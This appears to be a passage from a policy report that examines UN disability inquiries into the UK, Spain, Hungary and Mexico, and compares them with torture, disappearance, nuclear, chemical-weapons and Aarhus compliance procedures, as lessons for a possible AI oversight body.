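The members visited the houses, which were on the edges of small, remote villages with few services or none. Residents shared rooms and needed permission to invite guests or keep a pet. Staff from the old institution could enter freely, paid the bills and kept order. Many residents still went back to the institution every day for its workshops, food or health services. The Committee concluded that the houses were small institutions, as the sender of the request had alleged. A count of the people moved would have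 supported the government's account, because it would have left out the living conditions that the members saw on their visit.

On other points, the Committee had only testimony to set against the government's account. Hungary said public health care was available and it had a strategy to improve access. Witnesses said most health facilities were inaccessible, and the Committee accepted this without giving a count of facilities. The government also said residents and staff received training before a move, while witnesses called the training insufficient. The witnesses may have been right, but readers cannot judge how typical their experience was.

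The Hungarian government also said that people could challenge guardianship and placement in an institution. The Committee answered that these remedies were largely ineffective. It cited mandatory reviews, which left guardianship in place in 80 percent of cases in 2014 and in about 90 percent in each of the next three years. These figures alone can't rule out that most of the original decisions were correct, so the Committee also looked at how judges reached their decisions and found that they relied mainly on a psychiatrist's assessment.

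The Hungarian inquiry also shows that an investigator has to consider which outsiders feel free to talk. The Committee heard that organizations receiving public money were less willing to criticize the government openly. Smaller grassroots groups spoke more freely but had little influence. Some groups reportedly suffered reprisals for their criticism, such as restrictions on their visits to institutions. In November 2018, during the inquiry, several national disability organizations signed a partnership agreement with the government to review the housing program. The agreement may have been a sincere attempt to improve the program, but an investigator who spoke only to the large national organizations could have formed too favorable a picture.

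### Mexico: where official data ran out

Disability Rights International has investigated Mexican orphanages, psychiatric hospitals, shelters and other institutions since 2000. The organization says its petition led to the UN inquiry. It reported people tied down in painful positions, heavy medication used to control residents, sexual abuse and trafficking.

The Committee could not check these allegations against official statistics as easily as it had checked those about Hungary. Mexico's statistics institute counted 118,904 people in 4,701 public and private institutions in 2015, and 53,862 children in social welfare facilities in 2020, according to OHCHR's *Independent living and community inclusion, access to justice, and reparations* (2026), the Committee's public statement on the inquiry. The 2015 total covers all residents, disabled or not, and the Committee said the figures for children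 lacked the necessary detail. Many private institutions were also unregistered, so a census could easily have missed them.

The usual domestic watchdogs could not fill the gap either, because the Committee found that they faced obstacles and feared reprisal. This made the visit and the interviews more important. Committee members met adolescents in psychiatric institutions, and older women who had entered institutions as children and never returned to their families. They also interviewed people who had left an institution, gone back and left again, and Indigenous children with disabilities who described their daily lives.

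The findings in the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities' *Report on the investigation into Mexico* (2026) closely match what Disability Rights International had alleged. The Committee found physical restraint, punishment rooms, rape and forced sterilization. It also recorded that institutions had changed some residents' first and last names without their consent. People went missing when institutions transferred them, and the Committee asked Mexico to locate them. On several points it identified missing information as part of the violation. For example, nobody kept statistics on how often residents used habeas corpus, the legal procedure for challenging unlawful detention, or whether it worked.

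Disability Rights International said the UN had "affirmed" what the group had documented for decades, which is a fair description of the outcome. The Committee also heard directly from residents and other organizations. But readers of the main report cannot easily tell how much of each finding came from the group, the government or the visit. The main report mostly lists conclusions, because a UN limit on document length led the Committee to put the factual findings in a separate paper, along with the group's information and the government's replies. An official who wanted to rebut a conclusion, or a researcher who wanted to test it, would need both documents.

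### How long the inquiries took

The months in this table count from the date of the first request. The opening and adoption dates are those of the Committee's sessions, so they could be off by a few weeks.

| Inquiry | Request | Opening | Start of visit | Adoption | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | April 2013 | 12 months | 30 months | 36 months | 43 months |
| Spain | September 2014 | 18 months | 28 months | 35 months | 46 months |
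| Hungary | June 2017 | 9 months | 19 months | 27 months | 34 months |
| Mexico | Not in the main report | Not in the main report | Not in the main report | August 2025 | March 2026 |

Hungary's publication date here is April 2020, when the state's six-month period ended and the Committee's decision to release the report took effect. The UN issued the formal document that September. The figure for Spain is based on the date on the UN document, July 2018. Mexico's report came out seven months after the Committee adopted it, about the same gap as for the United Kingdom and Hungary.

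The visits to Spain and Hungary each took less than two weeks. Much of the remaining time was spent waiting for the next session, because the full Committee takes the main decisions and meets only a few weeks a year. In the Spanish case, a working group judged SOLCOM's information reliable in January 2015. The full Committee then had to approve sending it to the government, which had until November 1 to reply and replied twelve days late. The Committee opened the inquiry at its following session, in the spring of 2016, and told Spain at the end of June.

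Hungary's case moved faster because its steps happened to fit the Committee's session schedule better. The request arrived in June 2017, the Committee considered it in August, and the government replied within two months of hearing from the secretariat. The Committee opened the inquiry at its next session, in February and March 2018. The secretariat still took until May to inform the government, and preparations for the visit ran from October to January.

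The members needed time to arrange access to closed institutions, interpreters, and meetings with people from judges to residents. The Protocol also gives the state six months to submit its observations, so the Committee can't shorten that period. But it could probably save several months by letting a small group of members open an inquiry between sessions.

The delay did less harm to the inquiry than it might have, because the conduct under investigation continued. The Committee examined Spanish education from 2011 until it adopted its report in 2017, when the law SOLCOM had complained about was still in force. Three years would be much too long for an inquiry into one AI model.

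### What the governments disputed

The British government rejected all of the Committee's findings and recommendations. BBC News reported that it called the Committee's view of disability "offensive". Damian Green, then the minister responsible for welfare, complained that the UN measured success by how much money went into the system rather than by disabled people's work and health.

This is a serious objection, but it is more about how to judge the evidence than about the evidence itself. Green could accept every figure on lost payments and still argue that the reforms would help people by getting them into work. The Committee answered that many of the measures had left people with less support for living independently and had not secured their right to work. To settle the matter, one would want to know how many of the people who lost money found jobs, how many became ill or isolated, and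 how they would have fared without the reforms. Interviews and documents can establish that people suffered after a cut, but they are much weaker evidence of how a whole population would have done under a different policy.

In Spain and Hungary, national courts had already sided with the government on the main legal question. Spain's Constitutional Court ruled in January 2014 that sending a disabled boy to a special school against his parents' wishes was lawful and in his interest. Hungary's Constitutional Court ruled the same year that guardianship was a way of protecting disabled people under the Convention. The Committee considered that the Spanish court had misunderstood the Convention, and it found that Hungary's guardianship system in itself violated the Convention.

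The Committee and the governments argued over statistics, but they disagreed mainly about what the Convention requires. Hungary did not hide that about 55,000 people were under guardianship; it thought guardianship was legitimate. An outside organization has no special knowledge about whether guardianship is legitimate, and the Committee relied on its own general comments for that question.

Spain could also have complained about timing. The Committee judged its schools partly by a 2016 general comment on inclusive education, although the inquiry covered the years from 2011 and SOLCOM had written in 2014. Spain could not have followed the comment before 2016. The Committee could answer that the comment only explained a duty Spain had accepted when it joined the Convention. A stronger reply is that the Committee had warned Spain about segregated schooling in a routine review in 2011, so Spain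 could not say the finding was a surprise, even if it disagreed with the warning.

Mexico's government responded differently. According to OHCHR, the Committee's chairperson, Miyeon Kim, welcomed the government's recognition that institutionalization was a structural problem and its decision to accept the recommendations "as a guide". Accepting them as a guide does not mean admitting each violation, but the case shows that a finding based on a campaign group's report need not lead to a dispute over whether the group was telling the truth.

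The disputes in these disability inquiries put outside information to an easier test than an AI inquiry would. SOLCOM could point to a published law, and Hungary's own statistics office supplied many of the figures the Committee used against Hungary. If someone alleged that an AI developer had hidden a dangerous test result, the main question would be whether the result existed, and public records would probably not settle it.

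### The cases nobody can see

All four published inquiries ended with findings against the state. Any reports that the Committee rejected or dropped remain secret, so nobody can calculate how often outside organizations are right, or how often the Committee acts on a false report or misses a true one.

The four countries are also unusual. All belong to the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, and all have campaign groups able to document a national pattern and submit it to the UN. Britain and Spain also had active official monitors and extensive public data. No published inquiry covers a state that bans independent organizations or publishes almost nothing about its institutions. The method may work worst in such states, where the abuses could be more serious.

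Every one of these governments also agreed to a visit. The Committee can legally continue without one, but no published inquiry shows what it could prove that way. For Britain it might still have proved a good deal, because much of the evidence was in official documents. In Hungary it would have had the guardianship statistics but would have had to rely on other people's accounts of conditions in the small houses. Mexico would have been harder still, because official data were poor and, without access to the institutions, the Committee would have had to base most of its case on Disability Rights International and on former residents willing to talk.

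## How often the power is used and what states did afterwards

The Committee has published four inquiry reports since the Optional Protocol came into force in May 2008, about one every four and a half years. The reports cover fewer than one in 25 of the Protocol's States parties. The Committee has acknowledged at least five requests, counting the second one about Spain, but the true total could be far higher.

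### The missing figures

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities does not publish how many requests for an inquiry it receives, how many it refuses or drops, or how many are pending. Its report to the General Assembly on 2023 and 2024 has two sentences on inquiries. In them, the Committee says that it adopted follow-up reports on three inquiries and that it considered inquiry "matters", which could include a new request, a visit in preparation or a letter to a government about an old case.

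The same report gives much more information about individual complaints. The figures below are totals from its accounts of the four sessions. The complaints the Committee registered in those years are mostly different from the ones it decided, because a case usually waits years for a decision.

| 2023–2024 | Individual complaints | Inquiries |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | 18 | Not published |
| Refused as inadmissible | 2 | Not published |
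| Discontinued | 7 | Not published |
| Ended without a violation | 1 | Not published |
| Ended with a violation | 8 | No new report |

The *HRTB Weekly Update* (2026), a bulletin from the UN human rights office (OHCHR) on all the UN treaty bodies, also gives no figure for inquiries. It reports 306 complaints registered in 2025 and 1,604 waiting for a decision, as well as 260 new urgent requests to search for disappeared people.

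The Committee has good reason to hide which state it is examining, but it could publish an annual total of requests and refusals without revealing that. Confidentiality therefore doesn't explain the gap.

Nobody can estimate how well the reliability check works without a record of the requests the Committee refused. If the Committee had investigated four of six requests, the check would be letting most reports through, and the quality of the findings would depend on the investigation. If it had investigated four of 60, the check would be very strict and might be rejecting many true reports. The published record would look the same in both cases. A count of refusals would not be enough, because someone would also have to find out whether the rejected reports were true, perhaps by comparing them with the Committee's later routine reviews of the same countries.

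### Time, staff and money

The low number of inquiries could mean that few people ask for one, that the Committee is strict, or that it has no time. The evidence for a lack of time is strong. Since 2014 the Committee has had seven weeks of plenary meetings a year, plus 1.9 weeks for a smaller group that prepares the country reviews. From 2013 to 2024 the number of States parties rose from 130 to 191. By September 2024 the Committee had 66 state reports waiting, the second-largest backlog of any UN treaty body. First reports waited six years on average, and later ones waited four. The Committee blamed a lack of both staff and meeting time, but gave no staff numbers.

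Inquiries compete for those same weeks, and they also need staff to arrange visits and sort through the evidence.

The UN's cash shortage has made this worse. Some member states pay their contributions late or not in full, so the UN can't spend all of its approved budget. It postponed the September 2024 preparatory meeting by six months. At the opening of the March 2025 session, a UN official told members to expect the shortage to last for the foreseeable future, according to the CRPD Committee's *Summary record of the first part (public) of the 757th meeting* (2025). The Committee recorded that its next session ended on 26 August 2025, three days earlier than planned.

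In 2026 the Committee had five weeks of meetings, 29 percent less than its normal allocation, according to UN Geneva's *Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities Opens Thirty-Fifth Session* (2026). The cut led to delayed and canceled reviews. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights warned that the whole treaty body system could reach a "breaking point". UN Geneva reported that in March 2026 the Committee repeated its request for a third annual session of at least three weeks.

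Money explains only part of the delay. The Mexican inquiry took 61 months from request to publication, longer than any of the others. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities gives the dates in its factual findings. It received the request on February 26, 2021, and took more than nine months to invite Mexico to comment. Mexico replied two months later. In June 2022 the Committee asked for permission to visit. Mexico named contact officials, exchanged draft programs with the Committee and reaffirmed its willingness to cooperate, but it did not consent to the visit until January 2024, 19 months after the Committee asked. The members arrived that July. They adopted the report 13 months later, and it was published seven months after that.

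Mexico never refused anything, and the Committee thanked it for its cooperation, so a state can evidently delay an inquiry for a year and a half and stay on good terms with the investigators. More staff in Geneva would not have prevented the delay.

### The United Kingdom and Hungary

The British government had rejected every finding in 2016, so it had no agreed list of reforms to report on. In August 2023 the Committee discussed the follow-up with Britain's official monitoring bodies and non-governmental organizations, according to UN Geneva's *Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities Holds Follow-Up Dialogue* (2023). The Committee held another dialogue on the British inquiry in March 2024 and found no significant progress in its follow-up report that year.

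So there is no obvious British reform to credit to the inquiry. But the Committee was judging Britain against recommendations that the government had never accepted, and it reached its conclusion before the change of government in July 2024.

Hungary had more to report at its follow-up and may have taken the process more seriously. Its delegation met the Committee for an hour and a half on August 21, 2023, four years after the Committee adopted its findings. The CRPD Committee's *Summary record (partial) of the 662nd meeting* (2023) covers what both sides said.

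The clearest sign of the inquiry's influence concerned guardianship, where it had identified a weakness. Referring to the Committee's recommendations, the delegation said that Hungary had studied how ten other countries restrict a person's right to make decisions. Its supreme court had also set up a working group on how judges handle guardianship cases, including what they consider and how long they allow before a review. As a result, the government planned to revise the Civil Code in 2024.

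But it was still only a plan. Markus Schefer, a Committee member, asked whether Hungary really intended to abolish guardianship eventually. Another member, Robert Martin, asked whether the number of people under guardianship had changed. The record contains no answer to either question.

Other Hungarian measures are harder to attribute to the inquiry. The delegation said a new law, in line with the recommendations, required institutions with more than 50 residents to reduce their capacity by the end of 2025. Hungary had been phasing out institutions of that size since 2011, so the inquiry may have led to the deadline but not the policy. The share of chronically ill or disabled children whom the authorities placed with foster parents rose from 50.8 percent in 2010 to 59.8 percent in 2022, but the rise began years before anyone requested an inquiry. The number of foster parents trained for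 children with special needs rose from 1,055 in 2017 to 2,409 in 2022. The timing of that increase makes a link to the inquiry more plausible, but the delegation also mentioned higher pay for foster parents, which could explain part of it.

Hungary had also set up an independent body within the office of its human rights commissioner to monitor the Convention. The delegation presented this as a response to the Committee, although the Convention already required it. A member of the Committee pointed out that an international alliance of human rights institutions had downgraded the commissioner's office.

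Members of the Committee objected that guardianship continued, that some group homes still held up to 50 people, and that moving residents into smaller homes run on the same lines merely replaced one institution with another. The delegation replied that more than 5,000 people lived in supported housing, many of them in Budapest and other large towns, and that staff supported the residents and did not control them. The Committee could not check this for itself without another visit.

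### Spain and Mexico

Spain's government claimed more success. At a follow-up dialogue on March 18, 2024, its representatives said the Committee's recommendations had guided recent Spanish laws, according to UN Geneva's *Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities Holds Follow-Up Dialogue*. They said the share of pupils with special needs who attended special schools had fallen from 20 percent in 2017 to 16 percent in 2021. Disability organizations told the same meeting that segregation had almost doubled, citing 872 new special classrooms, an increase of 180 percent.

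Much of this conflict could come from the two sides counting different things. A child who leaves a special school for a special classroom in an ordinary school lowers the government's figure and raises the campaigners'. The government's improvement therefore does not show that more children were learning alongside everyone else. The Committee had already objected to the government's way of counting during the inquiry.

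The campaigners also said that more children were attending special schools. This may be consistent with the government's percentages, because the number of children in special schools can rise while their share of pupils with special needs falls. The delegation gave a total of 219,000 pupils with special needs in 2017, and 20 percent of that is about 44,000. If the total had grown beyond roughly 274,000 by 2021, 16 percent of it would be more than 44,000. UN Geneva's summary gives no total for 2021, so it doesn't show whether the number rose.

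The Spanish government was reporting to the Committee, so it had a reason to give the Committee credit. Spanish law now requires inclusive education within ten years, according to Gregorio Saravia of CERMI, which is part of Spain's official monitoring mechanism. The inquiry may well have helped, but the Committee had already criticized segregated schooling in 2011, and Spanish parents had been fighting over it in court for years. Meanwhile, the region of Madrid was building three new special schools. Spain's regions run much of the school system, so a national government that accepts a recommendation may be unable to carry it out alone. Amalia Gamio, one of the two Committee members leading the follow-up, concluded that Spain had not followed the 2018 recommendations.

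It is too early to judge results in Mexico, and the Committee has asked for a follow-up report within two years. *Diálogo sobre el informe de las Naciones Unidas* (Arreola, 2026) records the first reactions, from a public meeting on April 23, 2026, four weeks after the inquiry report was published. Disability Rights International and Mexico City's human rights commission organized the meeting. Juan Manuel Quijada, an interior ministry official, called for a clear route out of institutional care, with gradual targets, monitoring and a budget, and said this would not happen immediately. Pedro Ortega of the welfare ministry said the recommendations strengthened national policy.

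According to these notes, nobody announced a halt to new admissions, one of the Committee's listed priorities. The notes are brief and the organizers had requested the inquiry, so an official may have promised more than the notes record. Still, campaigners would probably have written down a firm date or a sum of money if they had heard one.

Mexico changed some laws during the inquiry. A 2022 amendment made informed consent the general rule for medical treatment, including mental health care, and a 2023 code recognized the legal capacity of disabled people. The government cited both in its defense. These changes may not have been a response to pressure from the Committee, since Mexico's supreme court had been ruling in the same direction and the Committee did not claim credit for either. The Committee found that the health law still allowed treatment without consent in loosely defined emergencies,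 and that many Mexican states had not yet brought their own codes into line.

### Whether findings matter without penalties

At the Spanish dialogue, Isobel Perogil, speaking for CERMI, described her nine-year-old daughter, who uses a wheelchair and needs full-time support at school. The easy option for the authorities was a special school 25 kilometers away. Perogil said that "if there were no consequences or penalties, nothing would happen".

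Much of the record supports her. Years after the findings, Spain still had special schools and Hungary still had guardianship, and the Committee saw no significant progress in Britain. None of these governments lost money, votes in an international body or any legal right by ignoring a recommendation.

Penalties would not necessarily have worked better. All four governments let the investigators in, and three later came back to discuss the results. A government facing a fine or suspension might have refused the visit, left the Protocol or never joined.

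Defenders of the procedure make the more modest claim that an official body's finding gives courts, parliaments, funders and campaigners something more authoritative than a campaign group's report, and that they can apply pressure the Committee can't. This is plausible, but the evidence is much stronger for some of these four groups than for others.

There is little evidence so far of courts acting on inquiry reports. Saravia told the Committee that Spain's Supreme Court had recognized the Committee's "views" as binding, but the UN uses that term for decisions on individual complaints, so the ruling probably does not extend to inquiry reports. At the same meeting, speakers for disability organizations complained that Spanish courts ignored the Committee's case law. The Hungarian working group on guardianship is a better example because it involved the country's highest court and dealt with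 a subject of the inquiry, but it reviewed judicial practice and did not apply the findings in a case.

In Britain, the House of Commons Library gave members of parliament a briefing on the inquiry, but this does not mean that they acted on the findings.

Pressure from funders is the most promising way to give an inquiry real effect, but it remains unproven. The European Union had helped pay for Hungary's housing program, and the Committee planned to send the EU its report. If the EU had then stopped paying for small institutions, the inquiry would have had a financial effect even though the Committee has no power to impose one. In the 2023 meeting, Committee member Rosemary Kayess asked how Hungary was using EU money and whether any of it supported existing institutions or created smaller ones. The delegation's recorded replies don't address the question, and the record mentions no EU decision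 to withhold or redirect funds.

The evidence is strongest that inquiry reports help campaigners. Within a month of the Mexico report's publication, Disability Rights International had brought officials from two federal ministries and the federal child protection office into a public discussion of it. Guillermo Hernández, who coordinates a Mexican coalition for disability rights, called the report a tool for advocacy. The report also drew interest from outside the disability movement. Mitzi Robles, who works on human rights at a civil society group, said that families looking for disappeared relatives should be able to search institutions. The Committee had already connected the two issues by asking Mexico to trace missing residents.

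The same campaigners also acknowledged the inquiry's limits. Hernández said Mexico had made little progress and offered no opportunity for dialogue. Diana Sheinbaum, of the legal organization Documenta, asked why there was no sense of urgency.

The inquiries seem to have changed what governments must explain more than how they treat disabled people. Spain had to defend its school figures in public, and Hungary had to describe its guardianship plans to people who knew the subject well. This has some value, particularly to organizations that their own government might otherwise ignore. But it remains unproven in all four countries that the inquiries improved disabled people's lives. A fair test would compare these countries with similar ones that had no inquiry, and four cases are too few for a confident answer.

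### Reprisals against people who helped

The published follow-up records contain no specific case of a government punishing someone for giving information to a disability inquiry, but they do contain signs of fear. When Hungary's delegation met the Committee in 2023, disability organizations that had taken part in earlier dialogues were absent. Gamio, who was also leading the Hungarian follow-up, hoped that the reason was not fear of reprisals or government funding. According to the CRPD Committee's record, her colleague Samuel Kabue said the Committee had struggled to get information from these organizations, which suggested to him that they were afraid to criticize the government.

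Hungary's representative answered that a national disability council had set up a new way for organizations to take part in policy, which he hoped would fix any communication problems. That would help groups that lacked a channel to the government, but not those that worried about losing their funding or their access to institutions.

An organization's absence is weak evidence of intimidation, since it might have no money for travel or have given up on the process, but successful intimidation would also keep it away. The Committee's report to the General Assembly covering 2023 and 2024 has no chapter on reprisals and no count of allegations, so outsiders can't tell whether the procedure rarely puts people at risk or victims are staying silent.

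The people most at risk are also the least likely to appear in any record. Disability Rights International was able to appear publicly with Mexican officials weeks after the report came out. A resident who had spoken to the investigators during their July 2024 visit would have remained under the control of the same staff, often with only a complaint box for reporting what happened next.

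## How other international bodies use information from outsiders

The disability committee's inquiry procedure had precedents. The UN convention against torture has had an inquiry procedure since 1984, and a 1999 protocol to the convention on discrimination against women set out another in much the same wording that states later adopted for disability. Treaties on weapons and the environment handle outsiders differently, and one of them gives outsiders no way to start an investigation.

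### Related UN procedures

Five other UN expert committees have a power similar to the one in article 6. They deal with torture, discrimination against women, children's rights, enforced disappearance (when state agents or people acting with the state's support detain someone and then conceal what happened to them), and economic, social and cultural rights. Anyone can send information to any of these committees.

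The table compares the first four procedures. Its sources are the Committee against Torture's *Rules of procedure* (2023), the Committee on Enforced Disappearances' rules (2023), the United Nations' *Rules of procedure for the Optional Protocol* (2001), which cover the women's committee, and the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's *Rules of procedure under the Optional Protocol* (2013).

| Subject | Trigger | Consent | Secrecy | Protection of sources |
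|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture (article 20) | Well-founded indications of systematic torture | Needed for a visit | Confidential, but the committee may publish a summary | Investigators ask the state not to retaliate against witnesses or their families |
| Discrimination against women (article 8 of the protocol) | Grave or systematic violations | Needed for a visit and for hearings during it | Confidential, apart from a summary in the annual report | A treaty duty on the state, which the committee can ask it to explain |
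| Enforced disappearance (article 33) | Serious violations | Needed for a visit | No general secrecy rule for visits | The committee can ask for urgent protection |
| Children's rights (article 13 of the protocol) | Grave or systematic violations | Needed for a visit | Confidential | No public naming without consent; urgent protection; public statements |

The torture committee has the narrowest trigger for an inquiry. It considers torture systematic when it is habitual, widespread and deliberate in at least a considerable part of the country, so a single death in a police cell would not be enough. Organizations that can collect dozens of cases can meet this test more easily than a lone witness who knows of one. The disability committee's definition of "systematic" is much easier to meet, because a law can qualify even if nobody intended harm.

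States can opt out of the inquiry procedures under the torture, women's rights and children's rights treaties when they join, as they can under the disability convention. The disappearances committee's inquiry power does not depend on a state's acceptance, according to ISHR, a Geneva organization that trains human rights defenders. But a state can still refuse a visit, which is the committee's main tool under article 33, so the lack of an opt-out adds less to the committee's power than it seems to.

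States can consent to visits in advance. Those that join a separate protocol to the torture convention must admit a UN subcommittee to places of detention. The subcommittee plans these visits as routine prevention, so it does not need an outside report to act. It normally keeps its own reports confidential unless the state agrees to publication or stops cooperating.

The disappearances committee works more openly than the disability committee. During its visit to Mexico in November 2021, four members went to 13 states, held more than 150 meetings and gave a press conference, according to YubaNet (2021). Mexico later took 19 months to consent to the disability committee's confidential visit. One country's experience is limited evidence, but it does not support the idea that secrecy persuades governments to let investigators in.

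Accounts of the rules on publication also differ. A one-page guide from ISHR says a committee cannot publish its full report without the state's agreement, though it can publish a long summary. The disability committee decided on its own to release its reports on Spain and Hungary. The torture committee's rules mention only a summary, and the committee must consult the state before publishing it but does not need the state's consent.

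The largest differences concern reprisals. Article 11 of the women's protocol requires states to protect people from ill-treatment or intimidation for communicating with the committee, including whoever first sends it information. The disability protocol has no such article, although states adopted it seven years later and copied much of the rest. The children's committee can ask a state to act urgently to stop a reprisal, monitor the state's response and criticize it publicly. It can also request interim measures during an inquiry if a victim faces irreparable harm. An AI body that copied the disability procedure would therefore adopt one of the weaker versions.

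Even the rules of the children's rights committee only prohibit it from naming people publicly without their consent. They would not stop a government from learning a name through the confidential procedure.

### Egypt: an inquiry without a visit

All four published disability inquiries included a visit. The torture committee's inquiry on Egypt shows what a committee can establish without one.

Alkarama, a human rights organization based in Geneva, wrote to the UN Committee against Torture in March and October 2012 alleging systematic torture in Egypt. The committee judged the information reliable that November. Egypt replied with a description of its laws and institutions against torture. In November 2013 the committee opened an inquiry and asked to send two of its members to Egypt. Egypt questioned whether Alkarama's complaint was admissible and later offered to send officials to meet the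 committee. After another six months in which Egypt did not agree to a visit, the committee told Egypt that it would continue without one.

The Committee Against Torture's investigators could not enter Egypt. Alkarama says Egypt refused to cooperate, while OMCT's *Committee Against Torture's inquiry highlights systematic torture in Egypt* (2017) says more mildly that the request received no positive answer.

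The committee had at least 146 individual allegations from Alkarama and reports from seven other organizations describing 94 cases. It also had material from UN officials and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. It looked for patterns in who carried out the torture, where and how they did it, and whether anyone was punished. The accounts were consistent enough for the committee to conclude that torture was systematic.

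Egypt answered that any torture was isolated and that Alkarama's allegations were hearsay. It also objected that the committee had treated Egypt's failure to answer specific allegations as evidence against it. These objections have some merit, because the committee saw no cells and examined no prisoners. Some of the organizations may also have interviewed the same victims or relied on each other's reports, so the two totals can't safely be added together. But isolated incidents don't explain well why so many groups gave similar accounts over several years, and Egypt could have let the investigators test those accounts.

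Even without a visit, the committee did not publish its summary of the inquiry until June 2017, 63 months after Alkarama's first letter. Egypt accepted many recommendations but refused to end incommunicado detention or create an independent authority to investigate torture. According to Alkarama, Egypt's delegation still denied at a 2023 review that torture was systematic. REDRESS's *UN Body "Deeply Concerned" Over Lack of Accountability for Torture in Egypt* reports that the committee, when assessing Egypt's compliance, described "numerous and consistent allegations" of systematic torture. The committee had also found systematic torture in an earlier inquiry on Egypt, whose results it published in 1996.

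### Taking Mexico to the General Assembly

The disappearances committee can also act without a visit. Article 34 of its convention, quoted in Scoop's *UN Committee On Enforced Disappearances Clarifies Its Procedure Under Article 34*, lets it urgently bring a matter to the UN General Assembly after asking the state for information. The committee can do this when the information it receives appears to contain well-founded indications of widespread or systematic disappearances.

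The UN Committee on Enforced Disappearances first used article 34 with Mexico. A federation of human rights groups requested the procedure in February 2025, according to FIDH's *Committee on Enforced Disappearances refers situation in Mexico* (2026), and the committee sent Mexico its questions in July (UN Committee on Enforced Disappearances, 2025). It published its decision on April 2, 2026, about 14 months after the request. The disability inquiry on Mexico took 61 months. However, this comparison overstates the speed of article 34, because the disappearances committee had been collecting information on Mexico since 2012 and had already visited.

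The committee also had less to prove, because it did not have to reach a factual conclusion, according to the UN press release in Scoop's *Mexico* (2026). It found well-founded indications of crimes against humanity, but no evidence of a federal policy to make people disappear. Mexico argued that criminal groups were responsible for many of the disappearances. The committee replied that, according to substantiated information, officials had taken part in some cases, or had authorized or tolerated them.

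Just Security, a legal website, reports that Mexico rejected the decision as "biased". Days earlier, the disability committee had published findings on Mexico, and the government accepted their recommendations as a guide. Mexico may have considered the disability findings fairer, and an accusation of crimes against humanity before the whole UN is also far more damaging to accept than criticism of residential care.

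In October 2026 the committee's chair, Juan Pablo Albán, was due to present the case to the General Assembly's human rights committee. Cuarto Poder's *Desapariciones llegarán ante la Asamblea General* cautioned that this was not a resolution against Mexico. Tribuna's *Rechaza el gobierno mexicano intervención de la ONU en materia de desapariciones* (2026) reported that by October 26 Mexico was ruling out any Assembly action because no member state had taken the initiative. Experts can bring a matter to governments based on outside reports, but at least one government must then take it up.

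### Nuclear safeguards and the disclosure of Natanz

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In August 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, told reporters in Washington that Iran was secretly building nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. It described Natanz as a nuclear fuel plant. That December, analysts at a private research institute used commercial satellite images to identify Natanz as a probable plant for enriching uranium, a process that can produce fuel for power stations or material for bombs.

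The IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, visited Natanz in February 2003. Iran had nearly finished a pilot plant there and was building a much larger one for more than 50,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors later found traces of highly enriched uranium, and the IAEA established that Iran had not declared nuclear material it imported in 1991. The agency's board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 and reported it to the UN Security Council in 2006.

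Building Natanz in secret may not have been a violation, because the arrangements then in force required Iran to declare a new plant only 180 days before bringing nuclear material into it. Inspections after the disclosure uncovered clearer breaches. An outside report can therefore be valuable even if its source can't point to a broken rule.

The opposition group's share of the credit is less clear. American intelligence reportedly knew about the site already, and some analysts suspect that a government gave the group its information. The disclosure may have mattered mainly because it was public, which made the site hard for Iran or the IAEA to ignore. The group was also a political opponent of the Iranian government and had an uneven record. In 2015 it alleged that Iran had another secret enrichment plant, in Tehran, but independent analysts found strong evidence against the claim.

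The rules of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) give an outside group no right to start an inspection. The agency's statute invites member states to supply helpful information but sets out no procedure for the public. The standard safeguards agreement allows a "special inspection" if the information from the state and from routine inspections is inadequate. Access to additional places normally requires the state's agreement, though the board can declare such access essential and urgent. In 1993 the IAEA requested a special inspection in North Korea, based partly on American satellite images. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

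The Additional Protocol, a model agreement from 1997, gives the IAEA wider access in states that accept it. Inspectors can ask a state to resolve inconsistencies between its declarations and other information, and can visit many locations at 24 hours' notice. Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's director, said in 2018 that the agency took no information at face value and assessed material from third parties alongside its other information.

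The IAEA can be open to unreliable sources because it has a good way of checking what they say. It has professional inspectors and laboratories, and it can compare a new allegation with years of declarations from the state. The disability committee, by contrast, usually sends two part-time members on a visit of less than two weeks.

### Chemical weapons: a power only states can use

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, any state party can request a challenge inspection of any site in another state party, including a private company's. The inspected state can't refuse, but it can protect unrelated secrets by negotiating limits on what inspectors see. A council of 41 states can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

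Outsiders cannot make such a request. The convention's drafters were creating a power to enter military bases and chemical factories at very short notice, so they had reason to worry that somebody would use it to harass a rival or steal secrets. The treaty requires states to avoid unfounded requests, and the council can consider making a state pay for an abusive one. A campaign group is not a party to the treaty, so it has no such duties.

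No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection. A government that did so might have to reveal its intelligence, could provoke an inspection of its own sites in return, and would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing. The simpler explanation for the lack of requests is that governments find these risks too great. Supporters can argue instead that the threat alone deters cheating, which is possible but almost impossible to test.

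The organization that administers the Chemical Weapons Convention has still used evidence from outsiders. Its fact-finding mission in Syria, set up in 2014, interviewed witnesses and obtained some material through non-governmental groups. No one had to request a challenge inspection for the mission to do this work.

### The Aarhus Convention: cases from the public

The Aarhus Convention of 1998 gives people the right to obtain environmental information, take part in environmental decisions and challenge those decisions in court. It has 48 parties, according to Solicitors Journal's *UK defies Aarhus Convention compliance*. In 2002 the parties created a compliance committee of independent experts and allowed members of the public to bring cases to it.

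A person or organization writes to the committee to explain how a party has broken the convention, and encloses supporting evidence. The sender doesn't have to be a victim. The committee rejects anonymous or abusive cases and considers whether the sender could have used national remedies. If it accepts the case, the government has five months to reply. Both sides can then take part in a hearing and comment on the draft findings, a role that sources don't have in the disability procedure. People who fear punishment can ask the committee to keep their information confidential.

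The cases can be local. Landmark Chambers' *Fresh Aarhus Challenges* describes a new one, in which an individual complains about the approval of an electricity substation in the Outer Hebrides. The plan attracted 860 objections, but only two objectors spoke at the council's meeting. The committee has not yet decided whether to take the case.

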